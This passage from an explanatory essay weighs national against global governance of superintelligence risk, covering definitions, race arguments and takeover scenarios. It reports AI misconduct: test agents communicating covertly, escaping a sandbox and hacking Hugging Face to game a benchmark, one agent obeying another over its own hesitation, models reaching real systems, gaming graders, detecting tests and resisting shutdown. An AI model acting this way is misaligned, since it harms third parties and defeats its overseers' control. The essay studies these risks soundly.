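# Should the risk from superintelligence be governed by nations or by humanity as a whole?

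## What the question asks

Twenty-two political leaders issued a joint statement on 21 September 2026 asking the members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution for the most capable AI models (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The next day, US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Associated Press, 2026).

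The two sides disagree about who should govern a danger that is still mostly in the future. Some researchers and some heads of AI companies expect AI systems to outperform people at almost everything, and fear that the makers will be unable to control them. Others fear that the makers will control these systems and use them against everyone else. In either case, governments have to decide whether each should handle the risk for itself, as it does its army and industries, or whether humanity should handle it together.

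Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early days of computing, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts. It has since reached the UN Security Council. At a high-level meeting there on 23 September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, both asked for international cooperation on frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time), according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

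### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess is not superintelligent, and neither is one that does most office jobs about as well as the people now doing them. The second would come closer to "artificial general intelligence", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, so matching humans is enough to qualify. This difference matters because people can often catch and correct a machine that is about as clever as they are. A large part of the dispute is about whether they could do the same with one that outplans them in every field.

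The US government now uses nearly the same term to mean something else. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and federal departments must now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". According to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the new term covers everything that US law already counted as artificial intelligence, which means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set. That includes film recommenders and banks' fraud filters.

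Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and not everyone has adopted the new name. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it. Giella found that even the State Department uses both terms on a single web page. The name of the US government's Super Intelligence Task Force therefore does not mean that it deals with superintelligence, and its recent guidance covers compliance in the use of ordinary AI. Spelling helps somewhat to distinguish the two meanings, since the industry usually writes "superintelligence" and the White House writes "Super Intelligence".

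Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not choose and nobody can correct or stop it. People also use the term for much milder events. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, cites a policy practitioner's complaint that the term covers a "very wide spectrum". Even a chatbot that gets round one of its own safety rules technically counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for severe cases, where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system must have capabilities that could undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere with the access to do harm. Experts differ widely on how likely this is. Some call it implausible, and others think outcomes as bad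 as human extinction are a real possibility.

The word "anyone's" is important in that definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can have it while another has lost it. Suppose a ministry owns a very capable AI and uses it to watch and outmanoeuvre the opposition. By this definition, the opposition has lost control even though the ministry still has it. That danger is real, but it differs from the danger of a system that nobody controls. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made this distinction at the Security Council meeting, where he listed loss of control, concentration of power and catastrophic misuse as separate threats.

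Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match those its makers or users intend. It is hard because developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour, and what a system learns can differ from what the developers meant to teach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "fetch the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour, so good results could not show which of the two the agent had learned.

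The same report's glossary leaves open whose intentions count, and allows for those of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. So a system can be well aligned with the general who commands it and still be catastrophic for a neighbouring country. Solving alignment would deal with systems that nobody controls, but it would not by itself stop people from using an obedient system to harm others.

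There are two competing ways to frame the risk from superintelligence. A national framing treats superintelligence first as a matter of one state's security, for that state's laws, forces and alliances to handle. Trump's assurance that the United States would watch AI through its own Department of Justice fits this framing (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). A species-level framing treats superintelligence first as a threat to humanity as a whole, for rules or bodies that bind every state. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the language of this framing at the UN when he said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The word "first" matters in both definitions because somebody can believe that an uncontrolled AI would kill people everywhere and still trust only their own government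 to prevent it.

### Harm, right and power

People debating this issue often conflate three questions: who would suffer the harm, who has the right to decide whether to run the risk, and who can enforce that decision.

If a virus escapes from a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, people on every continent may fall ill. It is much less clear who has the right to decide whether the research goes ahead. The host state licenses the laboratory and has sovereignty over the land, but most of the people who might die live elsewhere and never voted for anyone who approved the research. There is little doubt about who can enforce a decision. The host government's officials can inspect the laboratory unannounced and shut it down, while foreign inspectors would need that government's permission to enter.

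So "the threat is global" does not by itself yield "the authority must be global". A good national inspectorate might keep the laboratory perfectly safe, and then the whole world would enjoy a protection that one country provides. Getting from the global threat to the global authority takes extra premises, and most of the real disagreement is about those:

- People who bear a risk have a right to a say in it, even across a border. (This is a moral claim, and facts about viruses or AI will not settle it.)
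- A government that keeps the gains and shares out the losses will allow more risk than the rest of the world would accept.
- A body above the states could actually make them comply, and would not itself become a worse danger than the one it guards against.

Someone could accept the claim about rights, reject the claim about compliance, and conclude that humanity has a right it lacks the means to exercise.

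The fact that governments have the police and the courts also does not show that governments should decide. The host state has the power to close the laboratory, but that does not mean it may keep the laboratory open against the wishes of everyone who might catch the virus.

Public statements about AI tend to combine these things. Bengio told the Security Council meeting that the risks of frontier AI are global and that individual countries cannot contain them. These are separate claims, about harm and about enforcement, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If every developer near superintelligence were under one government, that government could in principle contain a global risk alone. Trump's phrase about a globalist scheme is mainly a complaint about the right to decide, but he also made light of the harm. In Borenstein's account, he likened people who warn that AI will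 kill everyone to those who warn about climate change.

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that both Trump and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, push people to pick a side. He finds it more interesting to debate which mechanisms would provide control. That is a fair complaint about speeches, but somebody would have to direct any mechanism strong enough to stop a developer, so we would still need to decide who has the right to do that.

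Who a superintelligence would harm may depend on whether anyone controls it. If no one does, it would seem to endanger people everywhere, including the citizens of the state that built it. One that obeys its owner would mainly endanger the owner's rivals and subjects. Two people can therefore agree that "AI is a security threat" and want opposite policies, because one is thinking of the uncontrolled system and the other of the obedient one.

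### Four positions

Most proposals come down to one of four positions, or to a mixture of them.

1. One state should build superintelligence first, ahead of its rivals. Trump is the obvious holder. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*, relays his statement to the General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", along with his claim of a large lead over China. Given how broadly his government defines the term, he may have meant leadership in AI generally. A case for leading in chips and software is not automatically a case for being first to build something smarter than everyone.

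2. Each state should regulate its own developers. Bernie Sanders, the senator from Vermont, called on Congress in December 2026 to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Giella reports. A ban is about as strict as regulation gets, but what he asked Congress for is still an American law, and developers beyond its reach could carry on.

3. A few powers should agree limits among themselves, the few being the states whose developers are at or near the frontier. Amodei is an imperfect example. At the Security Council meeting he proposed narrow agreements, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. His agreements are narrow in subject, however, and not in membership: he wants ones that all countries can support. The assessment systems would serve a pact between two or three governments just as well.

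4. Common rules should bind all states. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland and one of the 22 leaders behind the September call, leans this way. The institution he and the others have in mind would set standards, enable verification (the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it) and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. They asked only that UN members "explore" it, which is a good deal weaker than asking anyone to submit to it.

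A government can hold more than one of these positions at once. Trump wants to win the AI race and also wants the Justice Department to monitor the companies in it. A national ban might be a substitute for a treaty, or the first step towards one.

The positions depend on different facts. Building superintelligence first makes sense only if the winner can control it; otherwise the winner suffers the same disaster as everyone else. Domestic regulation protects a country from its own developers but not from developers abroad. An agreement among a few leading powers works only until a country outside it can catch up. Rules for every state need a way to deal with a powerful state that refuses them. No American or Chinese leader is among the 22 names on the September call, and Trump announced his refusal before anyone had drafted the rules.

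## If control fails, does it matter which country built the system?

One argument for treating superintelligence as everybody's problem does not depend on any view about fairness or international law. It concerns only what a system that nobody controls would do:

1. A superintelligence may have aims that its makers did not choose and cannot correct.
2. It could act across borders and overpower any state.
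3. Its makers' nationality would protect no population, including their own.
4. So an uncontrolled superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest version of this claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They predict that a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

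Their case begins with training, in which developers select for good results. A system can produce those while pursuing the wrong aims, as the coin experiment showed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Those ancestors' descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none. If a superintelligence's aims differed from its makers' purposes in a similar way, those aims might not include keeping people alive. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, describe two ways this could end in extinction. The AI might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

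The conclusion describes what would follow if an uncontrolled superintelligence existed, so someone can accept it and still think that nobody will ever build one. A ten-kilometre asteroid would likewise be a problem for every country, even though an impact is unlikely. Good news about alignment would make the conclusion less urgent but leave it true. If a superintelligence could not overpower a state, however, the conclusion would be much too strong.

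### Will the makers lose control?

Alignment may work, and Anthropic makes a careful case that it has worked well enough so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

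METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that case in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

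This is reassuring about July's models but is very little evidence about superintelligence, which by definition would not have the limitations that made those models safe. Those limitations may already be shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger of AI systems taking over AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

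Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is much more worried. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and Donald Trump would have as little chance of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the US military.

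Paul Christiano also puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). Over three years, he puts it near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). He told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Together, his two one-year estimates very roughly imply a 30% chance that people would lose to such a system if it arrived that soon.

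These are one expert's judgements, and nobody can check them, but his reasons are easier to assess. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports from the lectures that training rewards models for high scores, which is not quite the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour to suit (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks, and it gets weaker as models improve.

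He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. But three approaches with a 40% chance each would together give about 78%, provided that developers could combine them and that they failed for unrelated reasons. Much of the disagreement among alignment researchers is about whether the failures would be unrelated. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves while speeding up AI research, which means relying on systems whose alignment is still in doubt.

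So the claim that makers *may* lose control looks well supported. Rudaw (2026) reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI, in its preliminary report in July, found no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim, that makers using anything like current methods *will* lose control, goes well beyond this evidence. But an argument for global concern doesn't need the stronger claim, because even a 10% chance of everyone dying would be reason enough.

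### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had given its agents a very difficult hacking test and intended them to work separately and offline. Without any human telling them to, they found ways to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and searched other organisations' computers for answers.

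Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the local police about an attack before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network three days later and connected it to the attack the next day.

The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on a test that OpenAI was using to measure their skill. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other while breaking into another company's computers. Most agents already had a correct answer, obtained by cheating, but wrongly thought that the grader would want more. OpenAI found that the whole campaign did not improve their scores.

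*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, was available to world leaders gathering at the UN on 21 September. It describes the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. The panel found that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they are doing. AI failures can cross national borders, and no single company or country sees enough of them to spot every pattern.

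In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long expected to be dangerous in combination: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity but was more concerned about training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly violate safety instructions. It also said that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as of how companies run themselves. It made no recommendations and gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it warned against taking this uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

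Several critics think this reading is too lenient on the company. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, complain that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that talk of AI going rogue is self-serving hype that steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, finds deep flaws in AI companies' security and in how governments regulate them.

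Much in OpenAI's own account supports the critics. A team there had seen agents getting online without permission in late May, and the leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI was also not running the monitoring it used elsewhere on this test, and the company says that monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. If the critics are right, the remedy is a fairly ordinary one, a national regulator with power over a company in its own territory.

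But this explains why the agents got out, not why they were trying to. Better security would have contained them, but they would still have tried to escape. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, takes the darkest view, that companies "have already lost control of their products". Yet Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, calls for every country to license AI companies, make them liable and shut non-compliant ones out of its market. A national government can do most of this, so someone who fears a global catastrophe can still start with domestic law.

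An incident in Britain is a closer example of one country's AI harming another country than the case of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which both have headquarters in the United States. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5, an American model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

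These incidents show that a model can do things neither its maker nor its operator asked for, in whichever country somebody runs it, and that the victim may find out before the maker does. They do not show that any AI system could defeat a state. Booth describes the Hugging Face breach as serious but with limited immediate consequences, and OpenAI ended it by stopping the runs and locking the model away. A system that no army or government could stop would have to be far more capable, so the breach is poor evidence that one could exist. The successful shutdown is equally poor evidence that people could stop such a system, because it shows only that they could stop agents of this strength.

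### Could it overpower any state?

Andrea Miotti, founder of the pro-ban group ControlAI, thinks so. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that international security assumes humans control the most dangerous weapons. A superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives, able to overpower a country's security institutions. As evidence about existing systems, he cites the head of the US National Security Agency, who said that Anthropic's Mythos model got into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

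Besides computers, a state has soldiers, police, tax offices and millions of people who would not obey a machine. But Gibbs reports that Christiano expects an AI working against a government to have human help, since it could recruit allies and play off people whose goals conflict. If the government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. On this account, the AI would exploit existing divisions within and between countries.

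The best-known case against all this is "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to alter the world, and argue that people can keep deciding how much power AI systems get. They also doubt that AI alone will greatly outperform skilled people assisted by AI in tasks such as forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They would control AI through familiar engineering methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes. They think a business would want to see a system perform reliably in minor roles before trusting it with critical ones.

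If they are right, the argument fails because its claim about overpowering states is false. An AI accident would then resemble an industrial accident, and it would matter very much which country's inspectors were in charge.

The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to each side. The agents took power over another company's servers that nobody had given them, which counts against the view that people decide how much power these systems have. But ordinary monitoring would apparently have caught them in time. The deeper disagreement is about how far AI could surpass the best human teams in strategy, politics and persuasion. It seems able to surpass them by a lot at breaking into computers, at least in speed, but nobody has comparable evidence about governing a country or persuading an army to change sides. Since a superintelligence would by definition be far ahead in most of these fields,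 much of the dispute is about whether one can exist.

Containment is a more modest proposal. Developers could keep a superintelligence on sealed computers with no outside connection, so that it would not matter how clever it was. OpenAI had tested its sealed environment before the summer, but its agents still got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Even with a better seal, which is certainly possible, a superintelligence is useful to its owner only if people read what it produces and act on it, and it can influence the world through them. Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans with very little chance of controlling it. Containment also protects the world only if every developer practises it.

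Some people hope that rival AI systems would keep each other in check, much as states do. If several were about equally strong and at least one served human interests, a rebellious one could not simply take over. But developers use similar methods, so their systems may share the same faults. The systems might also cooperate instead of checking each other.

OpenAI found that its agents sometimes checked one another and sometimes cooperated. Some saw what the others were doing, judged it unethical and left. A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But one agent that had hesitated over an unauthorised step went ahead when another told it to, and the break-in continued despite the refusals. These agents were mostly copies of a single model, so independently built rivals might be better at checking one another. Even then, a country without a powerful system of its own would depend on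 someone else's for protection.

The claim that a superintelligence could overpower any state is the least tested part of the argument. Software can act across borders, but no superintelligence exists, and nobody can safely test conclusively whether one could defeat every government.

### Does a careful builder protect anyone?

Suppose a superintelligence that escaped human control could harm people everywhere. Many people would still prefer that a careful country built it rather than a reckless one, with good reason, because good security, patient testing and a willingness to stop all reduce the chance of losing control. But these precautions do not reduce the number of people a failure would reach. Someone in Nairobi has good reason to prefer a careful Californian laboratory to a careless one, but if the careful one fails, living in either place offers no protection.

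One developer's care also has less effect on the total risk than one might expect. Suppose that several developers each build a superintelligence, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on of losing control, and that their failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… With five developers at 10% each, it is about 41%. If one of them becomes extremely careful and gets its own risk down to 1%, the total falls only to 35%. If all five do so, it falls to 5%. (These numbers are invented, and shared methods would make the failures less independent. The sum also changes if the careful developer finishes first and stops the others, which is the main hope of people who want one state to win the race.)

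A careful country could also choose not to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they thought it would probably take a couple of years for the next developer to catch up. On those estimates, a country that holds back delays the danger to its citizens but does not remove it.

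It is also hard to tell in advance who will be careful enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests, built by an outside partner and separate from the British one, in which its Claude models got into real third-party systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had set it up wrongly and the connection was live. Anthropic's initial scan of about 141,000 test records found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as bad. The company takes the problem seriously and searched thoroughly, but only after the incidents had happened.

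The claim that nationality protects nobody has one gap, which is that training can still shape a system's behavior after its makers lose control of it. A government might train a superintelligence to defend its citizens, and the system might come to interpret "defend" as disarming every other country and preventing its own citizens from ever changing course. Nobody could correct the system, so it would be uncontrolled, but it would still treat people differently by nationality. A failure like this could spare the makers' compatriots the worst of the harm, but only by luck, because the makers would not have chosen the aims that led to this outcome. Another failure could just as well single out the makers, since they are best placed to interfere.

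### Four hard cases

The argument is clearest when one developer has one system and has plainly lost control of it. Other situations are less tidy.

Two rival states might run identical models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. People already do this with weaker systems. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports a widespread view that models with freely downloadable weights are three to six months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If training has given a superintelligence aims that nobody chose, both copies have the same aims, and running one in Beijing would not make it protect Chinese people. One state might still keep its copy under control while the other lost its own, because operators can use different safeguards. OpenAI found that its usual instructions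 and surrounding software could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But as soon as either state lost control, the people of both would be in danger, whichever country had built the system.

Theft complicates the case for trusting careful builders. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should halt progress on their algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence just as AI was rapidly improving AI, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. A thief would get the weights but probably not the monitoring or the staff who know how the model tends to misbehave. If only those kept the system under control, the theft could make it uncontrolled. The argument that it doesn't matter which country built the system would then apply in full,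 however responsible the original builder had been. If the system reliably obeys whoever runs it, the thief has gained a weapon, and the argument does not apply.

An uncontrolled system may also be too weak to spread, as with the Hugging Face agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment" risk from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The argument does not cover failures of weak systems, because they cannot overpower a state. Location matters a great deal in these cases, because the authorities where the computers are can order somebody to switch them off, and people in other countries may never notice. This holds only while the system stays weak, so one country's ability to handle a failure this year might not show that it could handle one a few years later.

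The last case is a superintelligence that faithfully serves one state. It might be as powerful as the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but its makers chose its aims and can correct them, so their argument does not cover it. Which country built it could matter more to the people it threatened than anything else about it.

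## The case for one state building it first

Some people conclude that if a superintelligence will obey its owner, then a state they trust should build it first. They usually mean the United States, perhaps with its allies.

Supporters of one state building superintelligence first argue that nobody can stop the race, because the technology is so valuable that some government or company will build it whatever the others do. Whoever controls it would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to prevail over all rivals combined. They think a democracy would use that power less badly than a dictatorship. They also think a democracy that is well ahead could slow down at the dangerous moments to make its system safe, which a country in a close race could not. The argument depends heavily on this claim about safety, because without it, racing would only bring forward the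 day when somebody might lose control.

### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling superhuman AI, made this case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. Lawfare reported that he was also raising an investment fund based on the same thesis. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the main hope, and perhaps the only one, was for an alliance of democracies to have a healthy lead. He wanted American AI companies to lock down their secrets, build their computing clusters at home and work with the military. Under his plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting rules on safety and non-proliferation.

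Dario Amodei proposed something similar that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, under the name "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries and use AI to gain "robust military superiority", while offering AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) cite these phrases as a clear reason for China and Russia to worry about their security.

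Amodei has since partly changed his mind. In January 2026 he still thought AI was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a more open coalition. Its members would share chips, deny them to adversaries and defend one another, but they would also have to reject AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

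In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else.

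Amodei still wants democracies to lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that, under his proposal, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, even if those projects avoided the risks, could dominate democracies militarily. Eleven days after making the proposal, he told the UN Security Council that AI was the most important global security issue and promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026).

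Anthropic could keep that promise on its own by falling behind its American competitors. Democracies as a group could keep it within Amodei's limit only if the safety work took less time than their lead gives them. Amodei has not said publicly what should happen if it takes longer.

A follow-up essay proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

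### How decisive would the advantage be?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but had military technology some 20 to 30 years ahead, and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. In June 2026, Amodei similarly wrote that a nation three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

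But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear state can deter an attacker as long as it could still destroy a few of the attacker's cities after losing a war. So, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a superintelligence gives a decisive advantage over such a state only if it can prevent retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, with sensors that find the quietest submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

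That may be possible, but the attacker would need to be nearly perfect. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 nuclear launchers, it would destroy all 100 only about 37% of the time. Missile defences might stop whatever any surviving launchers fired, but nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so a leader would have to risk losing several cities on the basis of an estimate.

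The advantage also has to arrive quickly. If AI improved armies gradually, Katzke and Futerman argue, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or interfere once they saw where this was leading. Bauschard similarly objects that better models alone don't make a state more powerful, because it still has to find the minerals for drones, build the factories and train the units. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do much of this work, but over years. His case that a lead of only a few months could be decisive rests mainly on methods that need less industry, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms and new biological weapons.

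An obedient superintelligence could quite plausibly give its owner overwhelming power over a state without nuclear weapons. It is much more doubtful that the owner could gain that power over China or Russia within months, but the case for racing is mostly about those two countries.

### Can a lead buy safety?

A country with a longer lead can do more to make superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner wrote that with a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin for safety. With about two years, it could delay for, say, six months in the middle of a period of very rapid AI progress, or move much of its computing power into alignment research.

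The actual lead seems to be well short of two years. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts it at six to nine months. He thinks it would be about 18 months if Chinese developers did not "distil" American models, or train their own models on the outputs of these better ones. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that China's best models were several months or more behind.

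The gap in computing power is much wider. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times China's total AI compute. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an analysis in which Huawei reaches 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These estimates need not match, because the first compares countries and the second compares chipmakers.

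Chinese models are only months behind American ones, despite having much less hardware. Anthropic, which argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead, attributes this to smuggled chips, the use of American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Anthropic has a commercial interest in this explanation, since it competes with the companies it accuses. But if copying does explain much of why Chinese models are so close, a country that slows down at the frontier also slows the rivals who copy it.

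Parrack concludes that the United States can probably take the risk of slowing down. As AI systems do more of the research, more chips mean more artificial researchers and more experiments, so the side with more compute could speed up again later. He adds that this might fail if China pooled its computing power when American companies could not, or if export controls stopped working.

Any time the leading state spends on safety also shortens its lead, and the plan works only if the remaining lead is still decisive. With an eight-month lead and Aschenbrenner's six-month delay for safety, two months would remain. Two months would be decisive only if AI were improving extraordinarily fast, and at that speed six months might be far too little time to make AI safe.

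A government would also have to estimate its lead, *L*, without seeing inside its rival's laboratories, and the theft of a model could reduce that lead to almost nothing overnight. Companies may find it hard to use a lead to slow down because a firm that does so loses customers to its domestic competitors. This is presumably why Amodei wants the whole industry to slow together.

### The Manhattan Trap

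Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman object to a race to build superintelligence, but they grant the two assumptions that make it attractive and ask what else follows from them. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments act rationally, understand what superintelligence would do and care above all about survival. Without a decisive advantage, no state would need to win, and if governments did not understand the stakes, they would have no reason to race.

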